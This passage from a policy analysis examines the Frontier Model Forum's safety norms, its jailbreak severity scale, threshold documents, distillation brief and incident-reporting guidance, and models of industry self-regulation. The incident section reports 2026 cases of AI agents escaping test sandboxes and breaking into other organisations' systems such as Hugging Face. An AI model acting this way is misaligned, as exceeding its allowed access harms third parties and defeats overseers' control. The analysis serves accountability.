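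The announcement names no individual authors and doesn't credit any outside expert with work on Version 1.0. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public affairs, thanked the Forum's team and "the security experts across member companies who put this together". Executives at Amazon and Google DeepMind also wrote that their companies had contributed.

The Forum combines the scores in the four categories to place a jailbreak in a tier. Its announcement gives no more detail than this, but Anthropic's draft explains how such a scale can work. An assessor first scores capability gain. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest of five levels, which run from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"). Otherwise, the assessor scores the other three categories and adds up the results to find a level. Anthropic intends each level to be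 several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can't lower the resulting level but may raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the weakness soon.

Anthropic illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have scored well above zero, since Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible if the aim is to decide what to fix first. But it also means that a jailbreak can be rated less serious because other companies have released equally capable models, even if the jailbroken model behaves exactly as before.

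People outside the AI companies might want to score that case differently. A hospital's security team cares about the total number of attacks it faces, so it might want a developer to fix the jailbreak even if attackers could use a rival's model instead. Researchers who find jailbreaks have a reason to want high ratings, while the developers, who wrote Version 1.0, have a reason to want low ones.

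The Forum plans to keep testing the scale by checking whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. These are the right things to check. If five security experts rated the same jailbreak at five different levels, the scale would be useless, however fairly the Forum had drafted it. If the Forum publishes the results, outsiders can judge the scale on evidence without having to trust the people who wrote it.

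Ferreira covered the framework on 10 November and comments close on 21 December, so the public has about six weeks to respond. The Frontier Model Forum plans to review the comments "in consultation with our members" and revise the framework where it considers them relevant. It does not promise to publish the comments, answer them or explain why it rejects any.

Consulting the members is reasonable because their engineers will have to use the scale. But a researcher might propose that a jailbreak should keep its rating even when rival models have the same weakness. That change would give the members' models more severe ratings. The members could argue against it in private, and the researcher might never find out or get a chance to reply.

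Other bodies are more open to outsiders. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, invites people to join the open working groups building its own jailbreak test, where they can argue about the method while it is being developed. When NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on an outline for an AI testing standard, it announced that every submission would become part of the public record, so anyone can read what the Forum asked for in its comment. People who write to the Forum about jailbreaks have no assurance that their comments will be made public.

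### The rules for consensus standards

Well-established rules for writing standards protect people who disagree. In the United States, the main ones are the Essential Requirements of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredited standards developers must follow. Developers must let anyone "directly and materially affected" take part, and they may not make a vote conditional on membership of an organisation. They must announce their projects, follow written procedures, allow public comment and try to resolve objections. They must also give anyone who objects a written answer with reasons, and let anyone still dissatisfied appeal.

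The federal government defines voluntary consensus standards in Circular A-119 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The circular directs agencies to use these standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Its 2016 revision describes the bodies that make them by the same five attributes as the 2004 statute on standards organisations, including openness and consensus. Consensus need not mean unanimity. OMB also acknowledges that agencies may sometimes need private standards made in other ways, particularly in information technology.

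In 2000, the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The committee wrote them mainly to stop countries and companies from using standards to shut out foreign competitors, so they apply less directly to the Forum than the American rules do.

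| Requirement | What it asks for | How the Forum compares |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (ANSI, OMB, WTO) | Affected parties can take part on fair terms | Does not meet it: outsiders may contribute, but only member firms appoint directors |
| Balance (ANSI, OMB) | No single interest dominates | Does not meet it: AI developers hold every board seat |
| Impartiality (WTO) | The process favours no supplier, country or region | Does not meet it: all six members are large American companies |
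| Written procedures (ANSI, OMB) | The public can read the rules for making decisions | No bylaws or drafting rules appear to be public |
| Notice and comment (ANSI, OMB, WTO) | Outsiders hear about projects and have time to respond | Partly meets it for the jailbreak scale: six weeks for comments, but only after Version 1.0 came out |
| Answers to objections (ANSI) | Each objector gets a written reply with reasons | No public commitment |
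| Consensus (ANSI, OMB, WTO) | General agreement after fair consideration of all views | Unclear: the Forum reports consensus among companies but not how it measures it |
| Appeal (ANSI, OMB) | An impartial body hears complaints about the procedure | No public procedure |
| Effectiveness and relevance (WTO) | Standards meet real needs and keep up with technology | Largely meets it: the Forum publishes quickly on current problems |
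| Coherence (ANSI, WTO) | New standards do not duplicate or contradict existing ones | Largely meets it: the Forum asks others to build on existing international standards |
| Developing countries (WTO) | They get help to take part | No public provision |

The Forum does well on the requirements that make a document useful but badly on those that protect people who disagree with its member companies. It could easily fix some of these gaps by publishing its procedures and replying to comments, without changing who sits on its board. Openness and balance would be harder to achieve because the members would have to share control.

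### Six developers and twelve others

ANSI's one-third limit for safety-related standards shows roughly how much control the member firms would have to share. If all six had a seat, the committee would need at least 18 members, and at least 12 of them would have to come from outside the group of AI developers.

The same limit applies to every other category, so the 12 could not all be academics. The committee might consist of six developers, six organisations that use AI (such as hospitals, banks and power companies) and six people from universities, government and civil society. If a seventh developer joined, the committee would need at least 14 outsiders. For standards that don't concern safety, the rule is only that no category may hold a majority, so six developers would need just six others. The stricter rule is appropriate for the Forum because its subject is severe risks to public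 safety.

Balance would change what the group could adopt. Accredited standards bodies commonly require approval from two-thirds of those voting, or 12 votes in a committee of 18 if everyone votes. The six developers would need six outsiders to support anything they wanted. The 12 outsiders could pass a norm over the objections of all six companies, which would give the committee some independence. That independence would be fragile because a single outsider who sided with the companies could block the norm.

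A committee can also be balanced on paper but not in practice. A start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's model counts as a user, but it may not want to annoy its supplier. A professor whose laboratory receives money from Google may count as a representative of the general interest. ANSI treats the one-third limit as a default and can approve other arrangements, so even an accredited committee may not follow it. Outsiders who lack the time or technical knowledge to argue with the companies' engineers will tend to defer to them.

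In its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Forum wrote that deciding which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". Yet it listed this decision among the areas where its members are "advancing work". A threshold for dangerous capability depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and biologists and engineers have no special authority on that. The Forum's process has no clear place for the people who would bear the risk.

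### Supporting standards without setting them

The Forum can fairly reply that it was never meant to meet these rules, since it claims only to support the development of standards. No law requires a trade association to offer an appeal to people who dislike its reports. Formal standards also often take years to agree on, whereas the Forum published five technical reports in ten months. AI is improving so quickly that some guidance has to come from a body that can act fast.

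The Forum has also helped to start a formal standards process. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to work on a standard for managing frontier AI risks. The project, INCITS 594, belongs to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an ANSI-accredited developer. Meserole endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement, and ANSI chose him to moderate a July session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. INCITS is part of a technology trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, so industry sponsorship doesn't prevent a body from following open procedures.

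The Forum has also tried to get its work into other formal standards. NIST has been preparing a "zero draft" of a standard for testing AI systems, which it plans to give to a private standards body as a starting point. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models and to draw on the Forum's technical reports when writing it. It also suggested sending the draft to the international committee that writes AI standards. If all this happened, a practice the companies had described would go to people who could change or reject it.

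This largely answers the complaint that the Forum breaks the rules for standards bodies. It is less convincing for the period before a formal standard exists, when the Forum's documents may be the most detailed guidance available. The Forum also doesn't always present these documents as just input for others to use. In April 2025, it described its report on capability assessments as a snapshot of current practices. Five months later, it told NIST that its comments drew on "the consensus we have developed" through the series that includes that report, though the same letter also called the practices "emerging". In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that the Forum had "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards", which a legislator could easily take to mean that the Forum had done the work of a standards body.

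Writing the first draft also gives the companies an advantage. In its letter to NIST, the Forum recommended that evaluators often consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This measure is useful, but it can make each new model look fairly safe if several companies release equally dangerous models one after another. A balanced committee could measure total risk as well, but someone on it would have to notice the problem, propose different wording and persuade the others to change a text that six large companies had already agreed on.

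Working on a standard also costs money. A company can pay an employee to attend meetings for two years, while a small charity may have nobody to send. INCITS 594 is open to both, but if most participants are developers, the formal standard could end up close to the Forum's own documents and receive little more scrutiny than they did, despite the better process.

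## How demanding are the Forum's norms, and do members follow them?

The Forum's documents contain few instructions that a member could clearly break. Most of the documents describe what companies already do, and when the Forum makes a firm recommendation, it usually lets each company decide what counts as meeting it. Four documents from 2025 and 2026, on biological risks, outside assessors, cyberattacks and incidents, are representative of how much the Forum asks of its members.

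### Biological thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, centers on a single threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. Reaching the threshold is mainly meant to prompt further risk assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum doesn't specify the safeguards or recommend holding the model back until they are ready.

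The Forum advises companies to use several tests to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. It also considers it "helpful" to check five abilities, such as helping to design a weapon or carrying out biological research without human direction. But it concedes that it is still unclear exactly what combination of evidence is needed. A company that ran two weak tests and concluded that its model was below the threshold would still have followed this advice.

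The word "significantly" gives developers even more discretion. The Forum acknowledged that developers must judge for themselves how much help is too much, and suggested that it "may be useful" to agree on what the word means. Nine months later, it repeated that sentence word for word in its report on cyber risks.

Companies also measure the help a model gives against different baselines. Anthropic compared its model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools are public now. Suppose a novice completes a dangerous laboratory procedure 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% of the time with today's public tools and 30% of the time with a new model. The model adds 25 percentage points on OpenAI's baseline but only 5 on Amazon's, so one company might add safeguards to a model that the other would release without them. The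 Forum explains well that a fixed year stops the comparison from drifting as public tools improve, but may become too inflexible over time. It left the choice of baseline open, so both companies would be following the norm.

An outsider can at least check whether a company has a threshold of this kind by reading its frontier AI framework. The Forum had taken the threshold from its six members' frameworks, so all six passed this check when the brief came out.

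### Outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what outsiders can do when a company lets them examine a model. They can check the company's tests, run different ones, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The report is useful to a company that has already decided to hire an assessor. For instance, it recommends asking outsiders to review a test's design early, while the company can still change it.

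But developers don't have to hire outside assessors. They "may" use them "where appropriate", and the Forum calls the contents current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards". Some of the firmest language concerns the assessors, who "must demonstrate" that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it. The company should provide "only the minimum information necessary". Outside evaluators already tend to get limited access to models and little time to test them. The Forum doesn't suggest a minimum for access or testing time, and it leaves rules for sharing the findings to future work.

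The report allows a company's own employees to do some of the open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams running the main assessments. An outsider would find it almost impossible to show that a company had not followed the report, even if the company had given no outsiders access.

The Forum has some good reasons for caution. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and assessors use such different methods that their results are hard to compare. A strict rule might mainly produce rushed assessments. But the Forum could recommend that companies let assessors publish a summary of their findings, with any dangerous details removed, since this would not require more assessors or better tests.

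### Cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum used stronger language in its February 2026 report on cyber risks, saying that once a company has added safeguards, it "must verify" that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level under realistic conditions. The report identified two core thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that can complete a whole attack without human involvement.

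A company that released a dangerous model without testing its safeguards would clearly break this norm. Showing that a company had tested them badly would be much harder, because the company decides what level of risk is acceptable and the Forum "does not prescribe an ideal combination of techniques". Outsiders would also need the company to publish its test results.

Even published results may not help much with comparing companies. The report lists nine public tests, mostly of hacking skills, that members have cited in their own documents. No more than three of the six companies cited the same test. Companies also give their models different tools and instructions during testing, which the Forum says makes the results hard to compare.

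### Do the documents lead practice or record it?

Both threshold documents mainly record what the members had already written. The cyber report came out in February 2026 and reproduces the companies' thresholds as they stood in January, while the biological brief reproduces those of May 2025. The companies' entries differ on two points that the Forum treats as important:

| Company | Baseline for judging biological help | Automated cyberattacks |
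|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and tools | Automated development and use of new exploits |
| Anthropic | Online resources of 2023 | Automation of sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None named | None named |
| Meta | Public research and tools | Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network |
| Microsoft | None named | Partial automation of small tasks only |
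| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

Google DeepMind's entries are the least specific on both points. Its cyber threshold was a model giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The Frontier Model Forum reported a general consensus that fully automated attacks require additional safeguards. To follow the report, Google DeepMind would have to add a threshold for automated attacks or explain that its existing one already covers them, as its broad wording might. On this point, the Forum asked for slightly more than its least demanding member had promised. The word "consensus" is also generous, since Microsoft's entry doesn't mention fully automated attacks either.

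In its cyber report, the Forum points out that its members' frameworks generally ignore highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be capable of the most harm. A body that wanted to lead practice could have recommended a threshold for them, but the Forum only noted that the question was open.

Recording current practice is still useful, because a new developer can copy the thresholds and an outsider can compare a company's later framework with the dated version in the Forum's table to see whether the company has weakened it. But the tables show only thresholds on which the companies agree, and the biological table also leaves out the lowest risk levels and several of Meta's scenarios. Regulators would probably learn more from a table showing where one company had set a stricter limit than the others.

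### Distillation and the choice of subjects

The Forum also has to choose which subjects to write about. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers a practice that costs its members money, and describes five ways of training a model on another company's outputs. In one, the copier asks the other company's model to write out its reasoning on hard scientific problems, then trains a new model on the answers. In another, the copier gets the model to grade other answers and explain the grades.

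In the brief, the Forum makes the safety argument that Meserole later repeated to Congress. It gives the example of a copy that writes code well but has learned little of the original's safety training, and so might help with cyberattacks. This is plausible, but the brief includes no measurements of how much safety training a copy loses and no actual case of harm from one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) was more open about the commercial side of the problem. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It warned about low-cost competition as well as missing safeguards, and said that distillation undermines American export controls. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in *Fortune*, described a long debate over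 the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The way the Forum defines the problem suggests that the commercial interest influenced the brief. The Forum counts distillation as "authorized" when a company copies its own model or when an open model's licence permits it. Adversarial distillation is typically covert and often breaks the original developer's terms of use. But a student model can lack safeguards even when the owner permitted the copying, and someone who breaks the terms of use could add good ones. If safety were the only concern, the Forum could have asked everyone who distils a powerful model, including its own members, to test the copy's safeguards before releasing it. The brief places no duty on members. In the Forum's defence, people who use thousands of fake accounts are probably less likely to take care over safety, and they can copy the most capable models, which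 their developers keep closed.

After the brief, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced on 6 April that they would share information through the Forum, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD. They planned to detect and publicly report Chinese efforts to steal their proprietary information.

Judging by the titles on its publications list, the Frontier Model Forum has no document mainly about several subjects that would demand more of its members: when a company should pause development, how long it should test a model before release, how it should protect employees who report dangers, and when it should refuse to publish a model's weights. Other documents may touch on these questions, and a small staff can't cover everything. But all four fall within the Forum's remit of severe risks, the first is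 central to the idea of a frontier AI framework, and the Forum addressed distillation before devoting a document to any of them.

### Incident reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, voluntary exchange of findings about risks. Incident reporting is formally notifying a public authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

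Most of the brief's recommendations are for the people who design reporting rules. The Forum recommends that definitions of an incident be narrow and precise, and that the companies that will have to report help write them. It says deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis. It also says that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels, and that sharing information there should not accidentally create a duty to report it. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum presented on the same subject at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. The slides are in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

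Each recommendation has a sensible reason. Broad definitions could bury an agency in trivial reports, and a company that has to explain an incident within a day may get the explanation wrong. But together the recommendations would also let members tell the government less, and tell it later. The brief contains much less guidance for developers themselves. It notes that companies with prepared plans and tested procedures respond better, and that they "may also benefit" from combining automated monitoring with manual review.

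Members soon faced incidents to which this advice applied. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

The companies were slow to discover some of these cases. In the best-known one, OpenAI's staff realised what had happened only after the victim, the AI platform Hugging Face, reported an attack by unknown AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July. CTech reported that those cases dated back to April. Another OpenAI case became public in September. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for many months.

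None of this clearly broke the Forum's norm on formal reporting, which depends on what the law requires. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face case. OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities anyway. The companies also did more than the Forum had asked by telling the public, because the brief has no recommendation on public disclosure.

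The record on sharing early warnings looks worse, though the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's staff found and cleaned up an earlier escape two days before the agents got out again and attacked Hugging Face. The Forum thinks companies should discuss events like that earlier escape through voluntary channels. If OpenAI had promptly warned the other members, Anthropic might have searched its records sooner. But Anthropic seems to have started looking only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that it received no private warning or that the warning did not seem urgent. The Forum has not published anything that would settle the question.

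The Forum also doesn't advise companies to notify the people whose systems their agents entered, though it lists "affected parties" among those involved in incident response. When Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar case in its own testing, it worked with the software platform GitHub to notify the users its agent had interacted with, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Forum could easily make such notification a norm.

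In response to the incidents, Anthropic called for "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments. Security experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fairly basic measures, such as watching the tests more closely and running them on machines with no outside connection, could have prevented the escapes or given earlier warning. The Forum's August 2025 report on outside assessors had already listed secure testing environments among the things the field still had to develop. Its cyber report six months later described hacking tests as taking place in isolated environments but gave no guidance on how to isolate them. As of September 2026, the Forum's publications list had no document specifically on the subject. The closest was a June brief on security practices for AI agents.

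The newspaper's August overview lists no disclosures by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They may have had no such incidents, missed them or kept them private. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued that the public knew about the failures only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. That is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack on it, but without OpenAI's disclosure the public might not have learned whose models were responsible. Freedman has an interest in the argument because he runs an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies, but their argument holds for the other cases. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate what share of incidents they report.

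### Independent scores

Outside groups have examined some of the members' safety practices, although not specifically against the Forum's documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regularly rates the leading developers. In November 2025, its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents, though the company may have had a private one. The institute also found the details of how members implemented and used the Forum's information-sharing agreement "unclear". Six months later, the Forum wrote that the sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" but gave no example that an outsider could check.

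More seriously, the institute's later AI Safety Index, which KQED reported on in 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The institute favours tighter control of AI, so its grades partly reflect its own views about what companies should do. But anyone can check whether a company has removed a promise by comparing two versions of its framework. The Forum has no document devoted to pausing that these changes could contradict.

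*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, an outside standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. The three reports, all from spring 2025, were among the most detailed in the industry. Each contained useful details that the other two lacked, so every company had left out something that a competitor had been able to publish. The Forum had released its own preliminary scheme for reporting biological tests in March 2025, but the companies may have had too little time to adopt it.

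These findings provide little evidence about Amazon and Microsoft. They also can't establish whether the Forum has improved its members' behaviour, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. But four of the six have retreated from their pause promises, so membership has not prevented them from lowering their own standards.

### Monitoring and discipline

The Forum doesn't appear to check whether its members follow its norms. None of the three mandates on its website includes monitoring members, and its list of publications contains no compliance reports or audits. The tables of thresholds come closest, but they compare only what companies have promised.

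There is also no public record of the Forum suspending, expelling or even criticising a member. It examines a company's safety record before admitting it, but has not published a procedure for repeating the examination or removing a member that would no longer pass. The staff may raise concerns privately, which could sometimes work better than a public rebuke, but outsiders would have no way to know if they had.

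After the 2026 incidents, the Forum could have asked all six companies to search their records, as Anthropic did, and published the number of cases without naming anyone. It has not said that it asked them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the detailed outside investigation of the Hugging Face case. According to Moody, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work and does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But its investigation concentrated on one week in July and did not cover the earlier escapes or OpenAI's own inquiry, so outsiders still can't tell how well OpenAI handled the first warning.

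## Why would companies write norms that constrain themselves?

The Forum's members have some selfish reasons to write norms that constrain them, even though nobody at the Forum seems to check compliance. One company's accident can harm the others, a good norm may prevent a harsher law, shared methods save money, and a careful company gains if its rivals have to be careful too. The strength of these reasons depends on the norm.

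### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe how American nuclear power companies changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. As the title suggests, each company's future depended on how safely the others ran their reactors. A utility executive quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said "we sink or swim together". Rees concluded that the industry's self-regulation had been remarkably effective. He called it communitarian regulation, meaning that companies kept one another in line largely through shared norms and peer pressure.

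Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that outsiders often can't tell how safe a company is or how it compares with its competitors, so they blame the whole industry or its most visible company. After the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, for example, investors marked down other chemical companies as well as the plant's owner. A careful company can publish details about its own safety, but outsiders have little to compare them with, and critics may use them against the company. Lenox therefore treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a shared fishery. Every company benefits from a good reputation, including those that do nothing to maintain it.

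An accident at one AI company would hurt the others mainly through the reactions of legislators and the general public. If one company's agents broke into a hospital's computers, any resulting law would probably apply to every large developer. But customers can switch companies. A bank that lost confidence in OpenAI after an accident could buy from Anthropic, which might then profit.

Lenox's point about disclosure also applies to the escapes of AI agents in 2026. A company that reveals its own failures invites scrutiny that a silent rival avoids. It should therefore want a norm that makes everyone disclose, even if it is acting only in its own interest.

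### Law, cost and laxer rivals

When the founders launched the Forum, American and European lawmakers were expected to push for binding rules that autumn (CNN, 2023). Lenox considers the threat of regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself. Legislators who believe that companies are already dealing with a problem may leave it alone or write a milder law.

A norm written for this reason can still be good, since legislators may ask whether it works. But it only has to satisfy those legislators, who know less about AI than the companies do. A norm that prevented a law could also remove the threat that had made companies follow the norm. Andrew King, who studied the chemical industry's programme with Lenox, writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat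 of regulation to discipline members. They also tend to have third parties check compliance.

Saving money is a less controversial motive. Bowen (2019) summarises the usual argument that self-regulation can achieve public goals more cheaply than government rules because the people with the best information make the decisions. Common methods also avoid duplicated work. The founders planned shared technical evaluations and a public library of solutions in their joint announcement of the Forum. The AI Safety Fund's first grants averaged about $333,000. If a biological safety test cost that much, six companies building their own would spend about $2 million, while a shared one would cost a sixth as much. The saving is trivial for companies of this size, but few people can write such tests, so sharing their time matters more. This motive leads to common measurements rather than strict limits,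 since companies can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on how much of it is too much.

Companies that want to bind laxer rivals could write much more demanding norms. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers to rivals and may lose the investors it needs to pay for computing power. According to Thomas, OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting the time it spent testing models before release. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

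If Anthropic meant this, it should be willing to accept a common rule stricter than any it would follow alone. The explanation would also suit a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise. The Forum would have been an obvious place to propose a common replacement, but it has published no document mainly about when to pause. The companies may have doubted that such a rule would bind anyone. As Thomas notes, the Forum has no statutory authority or compulsory membership.

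### Reputation as a club good

Companies in an industry share a reputation, so each has a reason to leave the work of protecting it to the others. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains how a voluntary programme can overcome this problem by offering members a reputation separate from the industry's. It covers environmental programmes, but its theory applies to voluntary programmes in general.

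One explanation starts from the economist's idea of a club good, which is excludable (its supplier can keep people out) but not rival (one person's use doesn't leave less for others). An uncrowded golf course is a club good, and so is the reputation that comes with belonging to a respected programme. SpaceXAI gains if the public comes to trust AI developers in general, but it can't advertise itself as a member of the Forum. Google can, and doing so doesn't reduce the benefit to Microsoft. In return for this reputation, members of such clubs usually give up more by following the rules than they do in fees.

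A club's reputation is worth more if its rules are strict, but strict rules discourage companies from joining. Lax rules can attract everyone, and then outsiders learn almost nothing from membership about who is careful. Potoski and Prakash also think a club needs three "swords", which are outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions, to stop members from enjoying its reputation while ignoring its rules. The Forum screens companies before they join, but it does not appear to use any of the three to enforce its published norms.

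Another reason for outsiders to be wary is that a club could earn a good reputation with strict rules and then quietly weaken them, because reputations change slowly. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders some authority over the rules, requiring large majorities to change them, or having another organisation certify the whole programme. The Advisory Board that the Forum promised in 2023 might have been a small step towards giving outsiders authority, although it would only have advised.

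Investors and customers sometimes punish a company for staying out of a programme without rewarding those that join, and this seems likely for the Forum too. Few customers probably chose Gemini because Google is a member, but Google would face awkward questions if it left. Google therefore has a good reason to stay but very little reason to do more than the minimum.

### Free riders and companies seeking cover

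A trade association that polices its members may drive them away. Jennifer Nash points out that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. Associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Even in the nuclear industry, several reactor startups are now balking at joining the industry's safety body, according to E&E News' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

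Companies can do little to force others to join. Lenox notes that antitrust law prevents them from collectively boycotting a competitor, and that a member facing punishment can leave. In the chemical industry, the free riders were mostly small companies or ones that made few chemicals, so their absence probably did little damage. SpaceXAI's absence from the Forum is much more serious, because an accident with one of its models could reduce public trust in the six members, however careful they had been.

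Companies with the most to hide may also be the keenest to join, because they gain the most if a programme gives all its members the same good name. This is called adverse selection. Lenox compares membership to insurance, because a company accused of negligence can point out that it followed the same practices as its peers. He found that the dirtier chemical companies tended to join their industry's programme. But Potoski and Prakash cite Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes as showing that some programmes attract leaders and others attract laggards.

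Adverse selection seems to be a minor problem so far, because the Forum examines applicants' safety records. But admitting only companies that already have safety reviews protects the Forum's reputation without doing anything about developers that lack them. Potoski and Prakash observe that a programme may achieve more by admitting laggards if it makes them improve.

Companies can also become careless after they join, which economists call moral hazard. Lenox warns that "best practice" can decline if each member, already protected by belonging, does a little less. This could happen at the Forum because many of its documents describe current practice. Suppose all six companies tested new models for eight weeks, and then competition led them to cut testing to four. An accurate survey of current practice would then report four weeks, and each company could truthfully claim to meet the industry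 standard.

### The least willing member

In this example, which uses invented numbers, six companies are choosing how strict a norm should be on a ten-point scale. Each company votes against any norm stricter than its limit, and the six limits are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

| Decision rule | Strictest norm that can pass | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| All six must agree | 2 | 6 |
| Five of six must agree | 4 | 6 |
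| Four of six must agree | 5 | 6 |
| The first company leaves and the other five must agree | 4 | 5 |

Under unanimity, the norm is 2, although five of the six companies would accept one at least twice as strict. A four-of-six rule raises it to 5. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has many more members, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that worked on a standard and three-quarters of all voting members, according to Potoski and Prakash. With six companies, a three-quarters rule would require five votes and give a norm of 4.

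If the first company leaves, the other five can unanimously adopt a norm with a strictness of 4. A crude way to compare the two outcomes is to multiply strictness by the number of companies covered. Six companies at 2 make 12 and five at 4 make 20, so the departure looks like an improvement. But it would make the overall outcome worse if the company that left had the most dangerous model.

Majority voting has a similar weakness in a voluntary body. The two companies that lost the vote on a norm of 5 could leave or ignore it. If both left, only four companies would follow the norm, and those four could have agreed on it unanimously without the other two.

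The limits may also change. If the first company had refused to go above 2 only because it feared losing customers to the others, it might accept 4 once it was sure they would all follow the norm. Unanimous agreement would then set the norm at 4 and cover all six companies. Meetings at the Forum could help bring this about, but promises between competitors give little assurance if none of them can check that the others are keeping theirs.

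The Forum's least willing member seems to have a strong influence on the group's norms, but perhaps not complete control. In its 2026 report, the Forum asked for slightly more on fully automated cyberattacks than its least demanding members had promised in writing, though this may still have been less than they were privately willing to accept.

### When following a norm pays

Agreeing to a norm costs nothing until a company has to follow it. Suppose membership gives a company a reputational benefit *B*, which it keeps whether or not it complies. Complying costs *C*. If it doesn't comply, someone detects this with probability *p*, and the company then suffers a penalty *F*. A company that complies ends up with *B* − *C*, and one that doesn't ends up on average with *B* − *pF*. A company that cares only about the expected result will therefore comply only if

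*pF* ≥ *C*.

If complying costs 10 and the penalty is 40 (again invented numbers), the chance of detection must be at least 10/40, or 25%, for compliance to be worthwhile. At 20%, the expected penalty is only 8, so the company does better by ignoring the norm. If the chance of detection were 5%, the penalty would have to be 200. If the penalty were below 10, even certain detection would not be enough.

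Because *B* does not appear in the condition, making the Forum more prestigious would give companies more reason to join but no more reason to comply, as long as they kept the prestige whether or not they complied. If a company caught breaking a norm were expelled and lost a benefit worth 40, the threshold would again be 25%, without any fine. The Forum could in principle expel members without any government powers.

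Vague norms, such as the Forum's advice to use outside assessors "where appropriate", make matters worse by reducing *p*.

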